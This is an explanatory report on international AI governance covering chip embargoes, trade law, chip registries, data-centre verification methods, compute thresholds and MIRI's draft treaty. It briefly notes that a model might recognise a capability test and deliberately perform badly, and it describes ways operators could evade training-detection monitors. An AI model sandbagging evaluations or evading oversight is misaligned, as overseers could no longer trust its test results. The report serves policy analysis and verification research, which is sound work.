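A chip embargo would hardly affect the United States, and countries that excluded it from their markets would lose access to most of the leading models. Chinese developers have a large home market and already face American chip controls, so they too would have less to lose than developers in a small country.

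Large states have occasionally faced aviation restrictions themselves. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They could do so because airlines had other planes to fly. Similarly, governments could probably keep out one dangerous American AI model while its rivals remained available, but keeping out all American models would do them far more harm.

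Russia's case is less encouraging. The EU put Russian airlines on its safety list in April 2022, but it had already closed its airspace to them over the invasion of Ukraine. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not put Russia on either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

Trager and colleagues respond to the problem mainly by making membership attractive. The leading AI states could have reserved seats on the IAIO's board, as leading nuclear states do at the IAEA, and would keep control over inspections of their own companies. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, adds that it could start with a few major players. This might persuade a large state that was already interested, but would not make the threat of exclusion more believable to one that was not. Trager and colleagues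 also assume that the leading AI states have begun to regulate AI at home, but the United States still has no federal licensing of frontier models.

A large state might also join and then break the rules without consequences. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. Panama and the Cayman Islands later spent time on the grey list partly because of similar weaknesses, but the United States has never been on it. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners under it. An IAIO would need rules that withdraw certificates automatically, because its board probably would not vote against Washington or Beijing.

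### Shrimp, gambling and steel

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning each other's products, but they allow exceptions to protect health and national security. Trager and colleagues think AI bans would probably qualify. A tribunal would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Following an international standard would help a ban qualify. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable how far trade law applies to AI.

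The closest precedent is an American law that banned shrimp imports from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from shrimp nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own rules, and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. It then began to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban. An IAIO would have a better chance in a similar case if it certified results and let each country choose how to regulate.

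An online chatbot is a service, so a case about online gambling may be more relevant. Antigua challenged American bans on foreign gambling sites. In 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that such bans could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and American companies alike when they took bets on horse races. A country that banned uncertified foreign models while leaving its own developers unregulated could lose for the same reason.

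The national security exception may offer less protection than it appears to. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected the American claim that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. But the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings therefore never became final. Trade law is unlikely to stop a large state from imposing an AI ban, although a legally weak ban would give other countries a better excuse to retaliate.

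### Blocking a model at the border

Governments can stop a shipment of chips at customs but can't stop people there from using a model on a foreign server. They do have some control over companies that want to do business openly. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. Many Italians used virtual private networks to get around the block, but a bank or a hospital would be unlikely to operate that way.

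Regulators could also require banks to block payments to uncertified AI developers, as American law has required for illegal gambling sites since 2006. Neither measure would affect models that are free to download, such as DeepSeek's, although Italy ordered a block on the company's chatbot in January 2025.

Products made using AI would be the hardest to police. A car may contain software that an engineer wrote with an uncertified model, and an inspector would find no trace of the model. Trager and colleagues compare tracing such products to certifying timber, where auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop, and they point to new methods for recording where digital files come from. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export rules to evolve. For now, it seems workable to ban sales of uncertified models but not of everything made with them.

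The comparison with finance has a similar weakness. FATF's standards work because most large payments go through banks, which regulators can supervise. Cloud companies could check their customers as banks do, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer with its own chips does not depend on any such intermediary.

### Later versions of the idea

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips freely and limited sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the rule as a sign that governments are willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. The rule did set such conditions for individual data centres, but it ranked countries mostly by their relations with Washington, and a country could not move up by regulating its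 AI developers better.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems rather than countries, through the accreditation networks that already help governments accept each other's product tests. This would be fairer to careful developers in badly regulated countries, and it could start without a new organisation. But it would miss models that companies keep for internal use, which a national licence could cover.

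*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors an agency with its own monitoring and inspections, so that states could be sure others were not undercutting the common standard. Such an agency would depend less on the honesty of national regulators, but it would need the access to companies that the IAIO plan was designed to avoid.

All of these plans need a standard to certify against. *International AI Institutions* reports doubts about whether an international body could write and update AI standards quickly enough. It also cites research showing that American and Chinese engineers readily cooperate on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. National laws still differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they differ even on whether a duty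 to report incidents specifies who must be told, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that fails to make one. Incident reporting would be a sensible first standard for the IAIO, because those four details are easy to write down and an auditor could check whether a country's law contained them.

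## Checking AI development through chips and data centres

An auditor can check whether a country requires developers to report incidents by reading its laws. It is much harder to check whether a developer has trained a forbidden model, because the evidence is on computers that the developer controls. Most proposals for an AI inspectorate therefore concentrate on chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, and few companies can make these chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

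### What inspectors have to establish

Suppose several countries agree that no developer may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless it passes agreed safety tests. Inspectors would then need to know who holds the chips, what the chips are running, and whether the developer trained and tested each declared model as it said.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the developer's account is true and that the model has the required properties. Undeclared work could take place on spare chips in a known data centre or in an unreported one. Anyone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so even complete knowledge of declared sites achieves little if inspectors cannot find hidden ones.

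The time available for finding a violation depends on the number of chips:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that speed, 100,000 chips complete 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes over nine months. Inspectors who visited a large data centre once a year could therefore miss a whole training run. They would need to visit more often or leave monitoring equipment on site.

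### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry would record every AI chip when it leaves the factory, and each later sale, move and breakdown. This resembles nuclear material accounting, except that each chip has its own serial number. A registry needs the cooperation of chipmakers and their customers but no new technology. Inspectors could start at TSMC's factories, though China would also have to open Huawei's separate supply chain to them.

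Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they could complete the 10²⁶ run in under a week. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but a registry that started today without them would have a large gap.

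Inspectors would also have to see broken chips destroyed. Otherwise, if a company with 500,000 chips reported 2% of them as failures each year, inspectors would be unable to account for 10,000 chips a year.

After a chip is sold, a server can check roughly where it is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless another machine answers in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes using tiny manufacturing differences between chips to guard against this substitution. The seller would record how each chip responds to certain computations, and servers would later repeat the test.

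*5G CATS* (2026) describes this kind of timing as the state of the art, and proposes a version that uses mobile networks and builds enforcement into the hardware. Current methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip sold to Norway is in China, but not that a chip sold to Singapore has been moved across the strait to Malaysia. Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips, but the company has not said when it will start the location checks it plans for specialised cloud companies outside the United States. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for exported chips.

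Export controls are a good place to try out these methods, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues. The United States already has a reason to know where its chips go, and any failures would show up before a treaty depended on the technology. But a location check only shows where a chip is. It would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests in the summer of 2026, because nobody doubted where their chips were.

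### Visiting the data centre

Inspectors with physical access to a data centre can count chips, check serial numbers against the registry, examine the cables between machines, and install cameras to show whether any chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says such inspections could begin almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspection as ready for use, although the most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible. A cheaper option is a video call in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera.

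A visit shows much less about what the chips are doing. According to an explainer from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. The same rack of chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a model the next.

One partial solution is to limit communication between chips. In large-scale training, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users (inference) needs far less communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. However, the owner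 would lose flexibility, and developers that switch chips between training and inference every day would resist strongly.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Sensors can show what kind of work chips are doing without reading the data. During training, chips repeat a cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating the model, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a chip's power draw to identify what kind of work it is doing. The study recorded 930 five-second samples from a single Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. The classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered before. The update step at the end of each training cycle was particularly easy to recognise.

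Their classifier learned from examples of training, and a cheat might train in a way that resembled none of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by teaching a detector only from examples of permitted work, so that anything else raises an alarm. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the type of chip most developers use, and tried five ways of disguising training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When he hid training among periods of inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

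These results are impressive for one chip, but the detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raise alarms at the same time, as they would during a large training run. Kimpson found a more serious weakness in how the detector learns what is normal, which it does from a recording made by inspectors. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

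Fitting a sensor to every chip would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether one meter could instead detect the rhythm of a training run in a whole data centre's power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that servers already collect. This would cost almost nothing, but inspectors would need to be sure that the owner had not altered the data.

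The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so power readings from much of a modern training run may resemble those from serving customers. The 2026 tests would be more convincing if someone repeated them on a large cluster doing this kind of training.

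A network tap provides more detail by copying the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all traffic in and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The gateway would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from the data that do not reveal it, so the developer would not have to show anyone the traffic itself. Inspectors could check any record the developer later showed them against these codes, which would not match if the developer had changed even one number.

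### Re-running a sample of the work

Commitments let inspectors audit a developer much as tax officials audit a company. The developer logs its work in small units, such as one hour on one server, and commits to each one. Inspectors then pick some units at random, and the developer must supply the original code and data so that a separate computer can repeat the calculation. If the result does not match the log, the log was false; otherwise, a program can check whether the work was allowed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a complete system of this type, in which the computer that runs the checks releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

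Inspectors would not have to repeat much. If a fraction f of the units break a rule, one random check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of units break the rule, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the developer logged ten thousand units or ten million. If only 0.1% break it, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they examine, they need about 600 checks in the 1% case instead of 300.

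This works only for logged computation, so inspectors also have to show that the log accounts for all of the chips' time. If they could not explain 3% of the activity of 100,000 chips over a year, the missing time would be enough for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, nearly four times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

Repeating the work also requires a computer that neither side can tamper with. The usual proposal is a neutral data centre that both governments help to build and guard. It could be fairly small, since it would only process samples, but it would temporarily hold some of the most valuable code in the world. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept, and accepting too much could let cheating go undetected.

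Cryptographic proofs could eventually remove the need to repeat computations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. It ran a 400-billion-parameter model at 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second on one H100, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would therefore add 7–9.5% to a company's inference costs, whereas repeating the same sample would add about 0.1%. The proof may still be worth the money for the most secret models, because nobody outside the company has to handle the weights. But FlashProve covers only inference,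 and a treaty on frontier models would also need to cover training.

### Company accounts of computing use

Developers could start logging their computing before any government requires it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record all its computing, sort it into categories such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish the totals every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the figures, which are meant to show whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down. In the paper's example, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

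They concede that a determined company could defeat their basic method, but estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is too small to hide the difference between 66% and 20%, but it could hide a training run, since 6% of the computing that 100,000 chips do in a year is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company accounts are therefore better suited to checking a slowdown than a ban on particular models.

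Classification is probably the weakest part of the plan, because safety research often also improves a model's capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had labelled as unrelated to capabilities. If 5% of the computing under that label were really for capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 79% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

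Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its computing, and the company wants its embedded outside evaluators to check them. Their checks would be a useful trial of the auditing method, though Anthropic has much less reason to deceive evaluators it has invited than a state would have to deceive a rival's inspectors.

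### Features built into chips

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, in which the chip runs a program in a protected area and produces a digitally signed statement about its own software. Two parties can agree on a program, run it on secret data, and see only the result. Inspectors could use this to test a model without seeing its weights, and to check that the model they test is the one the company uses.

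The existing features have limits. *5G CATS* notes that Nvidia's service verifies the chip's internal software and its protected mode but not its location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state that physically possesses them.

New chip features would take much longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect it to take several years for redesigned chips to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply. Nvidia and Huawei might both have to cooperate. A government would also have to trust a rival's chip, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If an American company designed the reporting feature, China could reasonably suspect that it also sent information to Washington.

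Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap does not have to be as fast as an AI chip, so an older factory could make it from a simple design that both governments had inspected. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. That seems optimistic for anything meant to withstand a hostile intelligence service. Separate devices still look like the better investment, because inspectors could add them to chips already in use.

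### Employees and intelligence agencies

Employees can reveal what no sensor would record, such as an instruction to keep a project out of the log. An inspectorate could interview engineers and run a confidential channel for whistleblowers, protecting them and perhaps rewarding them. These measures would require access to staff but hardly any technology, so governments could set them up quickly.

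Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret training run when more people know about it. If each of those people independently had a 1% chance of reporting it during the year, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Employees' decisions are not independent, since one arrest could silence everyone, and a state that prosecutes whistleblowers as spies can lower the chance of a report much further. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as AI does more of the research and secret projects need fewer people.

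Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the target country's permission, using satellites, informants and intercepted messages. They already do this, and it is the only method that works against a state outside the agreement. But an agency that finds something may not want to explain how it knows. Other governments then have to trust a claim they can't check, and such a claim is much less useful for building a case than an inspector's report.

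### Three studies and their lead times

Three long studies have assessed the methods as a group. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Baker and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts for theirs. Harack and colleagues produced theirs for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025.

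| | MIRI (2024) | Six layers (2025) | Oxford Martin (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Strong political will, and cheating by well-resourced states | Rules apply only to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months | Training across many small sites works well, methods improve quickly, armed forces use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work |
| Main finding | Many agreements are feasible, even soon, if inspectors have enough access | Six largely separate methods could back each other up | States could verify rules on data centres within a few years, but hardly any on AI weapons |
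| Usable first | Site inspections | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Agreements to pool resources, which need little new verification |
| Lead time for new technology | Under two years to design and test one kind of monitoring device, and years of research for most methods | Depends on solving a list of open research problems | Perhaps several months for separate devices, several years for new chips |

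Baker and colleagues recommend six verification methods: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each could verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. This probably overrates the three methods that rely on people, since a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at the same time. Harack and colleagues consider methods based on staff too unreliable to be the main way of verifying an agreement, while Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective.

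The studies also disagree about small data centres. Baker and colleagues leave out work that needs fewer than thousands of chips, partly to keep governments from monitoring everyone's computers. The Oxford Martin report assumes developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover those too. Scher and Thiergart think a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring, because several such sites could work together. The two more cautious studies are more persuasive, since training methods keep improving and anyone cheating can choose the size of their data centres.

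A third disagreement was over how well power measurements can classify a chip's work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably be difficult if the owner was trying to hide the work. Kimpson's team and Gargiulo and Kulp got better results than that judgment suggested, but each team measured a single chip in conditions it controlled.

Verification technology is not yet ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would likewise require owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not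 verify. Verification research is cheap compared with leaving data centres idle, so even companies that oppose a pause have a reason to pay for it.

### How compute thresholds erode

All these methods work best for large training runs, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If training becomes six times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, or 1/36 as much. The table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model on chips as fast as an H100.

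| | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 8 years |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 16 months |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours | 13 days |

By this measure, a group of 1,000 chips is therefore harmless today, but after two years it could train the model in less than three months. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. Faster chips would shorten training times further.

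*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some highly capable models. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would cover more of its own models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

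Some developers still use much more compute. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's figures, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also calculates that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. An inspectorate could not rely on public estimates and would need declarations from developers.

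In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed. Another user replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Both points are reasonable. Anthropic also spent heavily on research and experiments before the final training run, so its figures do not show that a small company could build a frontier model cheaply. But a rival that stole or rediscovered its methods could avoid much of that expense.

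Lowering the threshold every year would keep it at the same level of capability. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall below 5 × 10²³ after three years, and would then apply to many universities and ordinary companies. The alternative is to slow the spread of efficient training methods by restricting the publication of research. Either approach would greatly reduce support for an agreement.

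### Tests of capability as a threshold

A threshold based on what a model can do would not erode in this way. Regulators could apply it to any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help, however much computing it took to train. McCandlish wants rules to depend on capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a training run.

Inspectors would have to ensure that they were testing the right model, that the test didn't leak the developer's weights or the test questions, and that the results were valid. Confidential computing can help with the first two. The third is a scientific problem, and MIRI's *Summary* of its survey, updated in 2026, warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

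A low score on a hacking test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it completes 20 of 40 tasks. A model that completes 18 is legal, but a month later somebody may find better instructions or software that raise its score to 25. Regulators could allow a margin by setting the threshold at 12, but this would also restrict some models that never become dangerous. A model might also recognise the test and perform badly on purpose.

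Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is a single number that developers already track, and unlike compute, it reflects improvements in training methods. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

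The most workable arrangement would probably use both kinds of threshold. A low compute threshold would determine which developers had to declare their work and admit inspectors, since inspectors can estimate compute before a model exists. Tests during and after training would determine what developers could do with the model. An error in the compute threshold would then lead to some unnecessary paperwork or a few missed models, but the threshold alone would not determine what was legal.

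### Secrecy

Developers fear that inspectors will steal their methods, and governments fear that inspectors will learn how their armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. Exempting military data centres would ease governments' fear, but it would also give every government an obvious place to do forbidden work.

Harack and colleagues assume that even secret military computing may need verification. They recommend keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors checking chips do not also see, for example, a new missile. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. This would address the worry, strengthened by Iran's experience, that an attacker could use inspection reports to choose targets.

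The monitoring equipment could itself do harm. A network tap that copies all the data in a cluster would be very valuable to a spy, and a hacker might switch off a chip that was designed to let a regulator do so remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend that any device able to stop a chip should need approval from several parties. They also want to limit monitoring to very large operations, because governments could use the same equipment against their own citizens.

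American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options into oversight by people, mathematical proofs, and monitoring built into infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. If they build a device and test it by attacking it together, both learn what the device can and cannot do, and neither has to accept one from the other that it cannot inspect.

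### Small hidden sites

Electricity use can reveal a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from satellites or a power company. But after two years of progress, 10,000 chips could train the same model in eight days. They would draw only about 13 megawatts, as many factories do.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how a state might spread a secret training project over several industrial sites. It assumes that the state can hide chips at a site whose normal load is at least five times the load of the chips. At an industrial plant that uses 150 megawatts, it could then hide 30 megawatts of chips, or roughly 23,000 H100s. Splitting the chips into smaller groups makes more sites suitable, but the project then needs more sites, and inspectors have to find only one to expose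 it.

Suppose that a country has 1,000 suitable sites and 10 of them hide chips. Inspectors would need about 260 random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10, or 950 visits if only one site hides chips. The chemical weapons inspectorate made 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2025, so random visits alone would be a very expensive way to search. Inspectors would first have to shorten the list using power records, satellite images, chip registries and tips from employees.

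The search has to succeed while the chips are still running. The same paper observes that a rational state cheats only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is less than the gain multiplied by the chance of escaping. This assumes that a state caught in time also loses the gain. If the chance of detection is 40% and the gain is €2 billion, a penalty above €3 billion is enough to deter cheating. If the state kept the gain even when caught, the penalty would have to exceed €5 billion. Finding a secret run halfway through is therefore worth much more than proving a year later that it took place.

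### Models already released

These methods are little help with models whose weights are already on the internet. Adapting such a model to a new purpose takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it, so inspectors would have to monitor the computers of small businesses and private individuals. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude those computers from monitoring.

Inspectors could do more to monitor models whose weights developers keep private. If the weights never leave a few well-guarded data centres, every copy runs on chips that inspectors can watch, so inspectors could check that safeguards remain switched on. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ways to monitor how developers use their models. It depends on protecting the weights from theft, which both inspectors and companies want.

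An agreement would therefore have to require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. This would heavily restrict companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have built much of their following by giving models away. The protection would also be temporary. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, then two years after a developer withholds a dangerous model, another group could train an equally capable one with a thirty-sixth of the computing power, and might publish it.

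## Draft treaties to license or halt frontier development

If training keeps getting cheaper, inspectors who monitor only large training runs will miss more every year. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore restrict AI research as well as computing power. It would halt frontier development, possibly for decades. Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would work more like a licence. Developers could keep training larger models unless government institutes found the risks unacceptable. In a third proposal, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

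### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that capability, so the limits apply to training compute. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a company could not defend itself by saying it only wanted a better coding assistant.

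| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Banned |

These limits are far below the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 940 times as much compute as the draft would allow. Companies could keep selling the models they already have, and the treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

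Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have to register each cluster and make sure it was in a monitored facility. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore train small models freely, but a banned model would take too long to train on a cluster that small.

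That reasoning holds only if training methods stop improving. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, after two years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 81 days. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Governments could not fund, host or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish people who carried it out.

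The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. According to the draft, the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers may be enough to develop a good idea.

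### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

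Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, so two governments could rewrite every other member's obligations. The draft favors a small Council because it can act quickly, and predicts that the Council will admit other powerful states. India or France would probably insist on a seat before signing.

Taiwan cannot join most treaties, so the draft would copy an existing nuclear arrangement for it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

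### States that stay out or leave

The draft estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. In a separate essay, MIRI adds import bans on non-parties' AI services and the threat of arrest for researchers who move abroad to do banned work. States that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring.

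This would put great pressure on most countries, because hardly any can make advanced chips without American, Chinese or allied suppliers. But researchers in a country outside the treaty could still look for training methods that need less computing power. MIRI accepts that such progress could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though it expects that a state with little computing power would need many years to achieve this. That may be too optimistic, since the state could also steal methods that companies had already found.

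A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would prevent a state from importing technology as a member and then leaving with it. The rule is plausible for a small country, but the United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry to leave, and a government angry enough to withdraw would be unlikely to do that.

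The draft suggests stronger options, such as "mutual killswitches" that would let the US and Chinese governments permanently shut down each other's clusters. The killswitches would make withdrawal much less attractive, but they would also give each government a weapon to use against the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

### A banned training run under the MIRI draft

Suppose that an American company has hidden 10,000 H100s in an industrial plant and starts a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit. At the speed assumed for an H100 in earlier examples, the run takes a little under six days. The response could go as follows:

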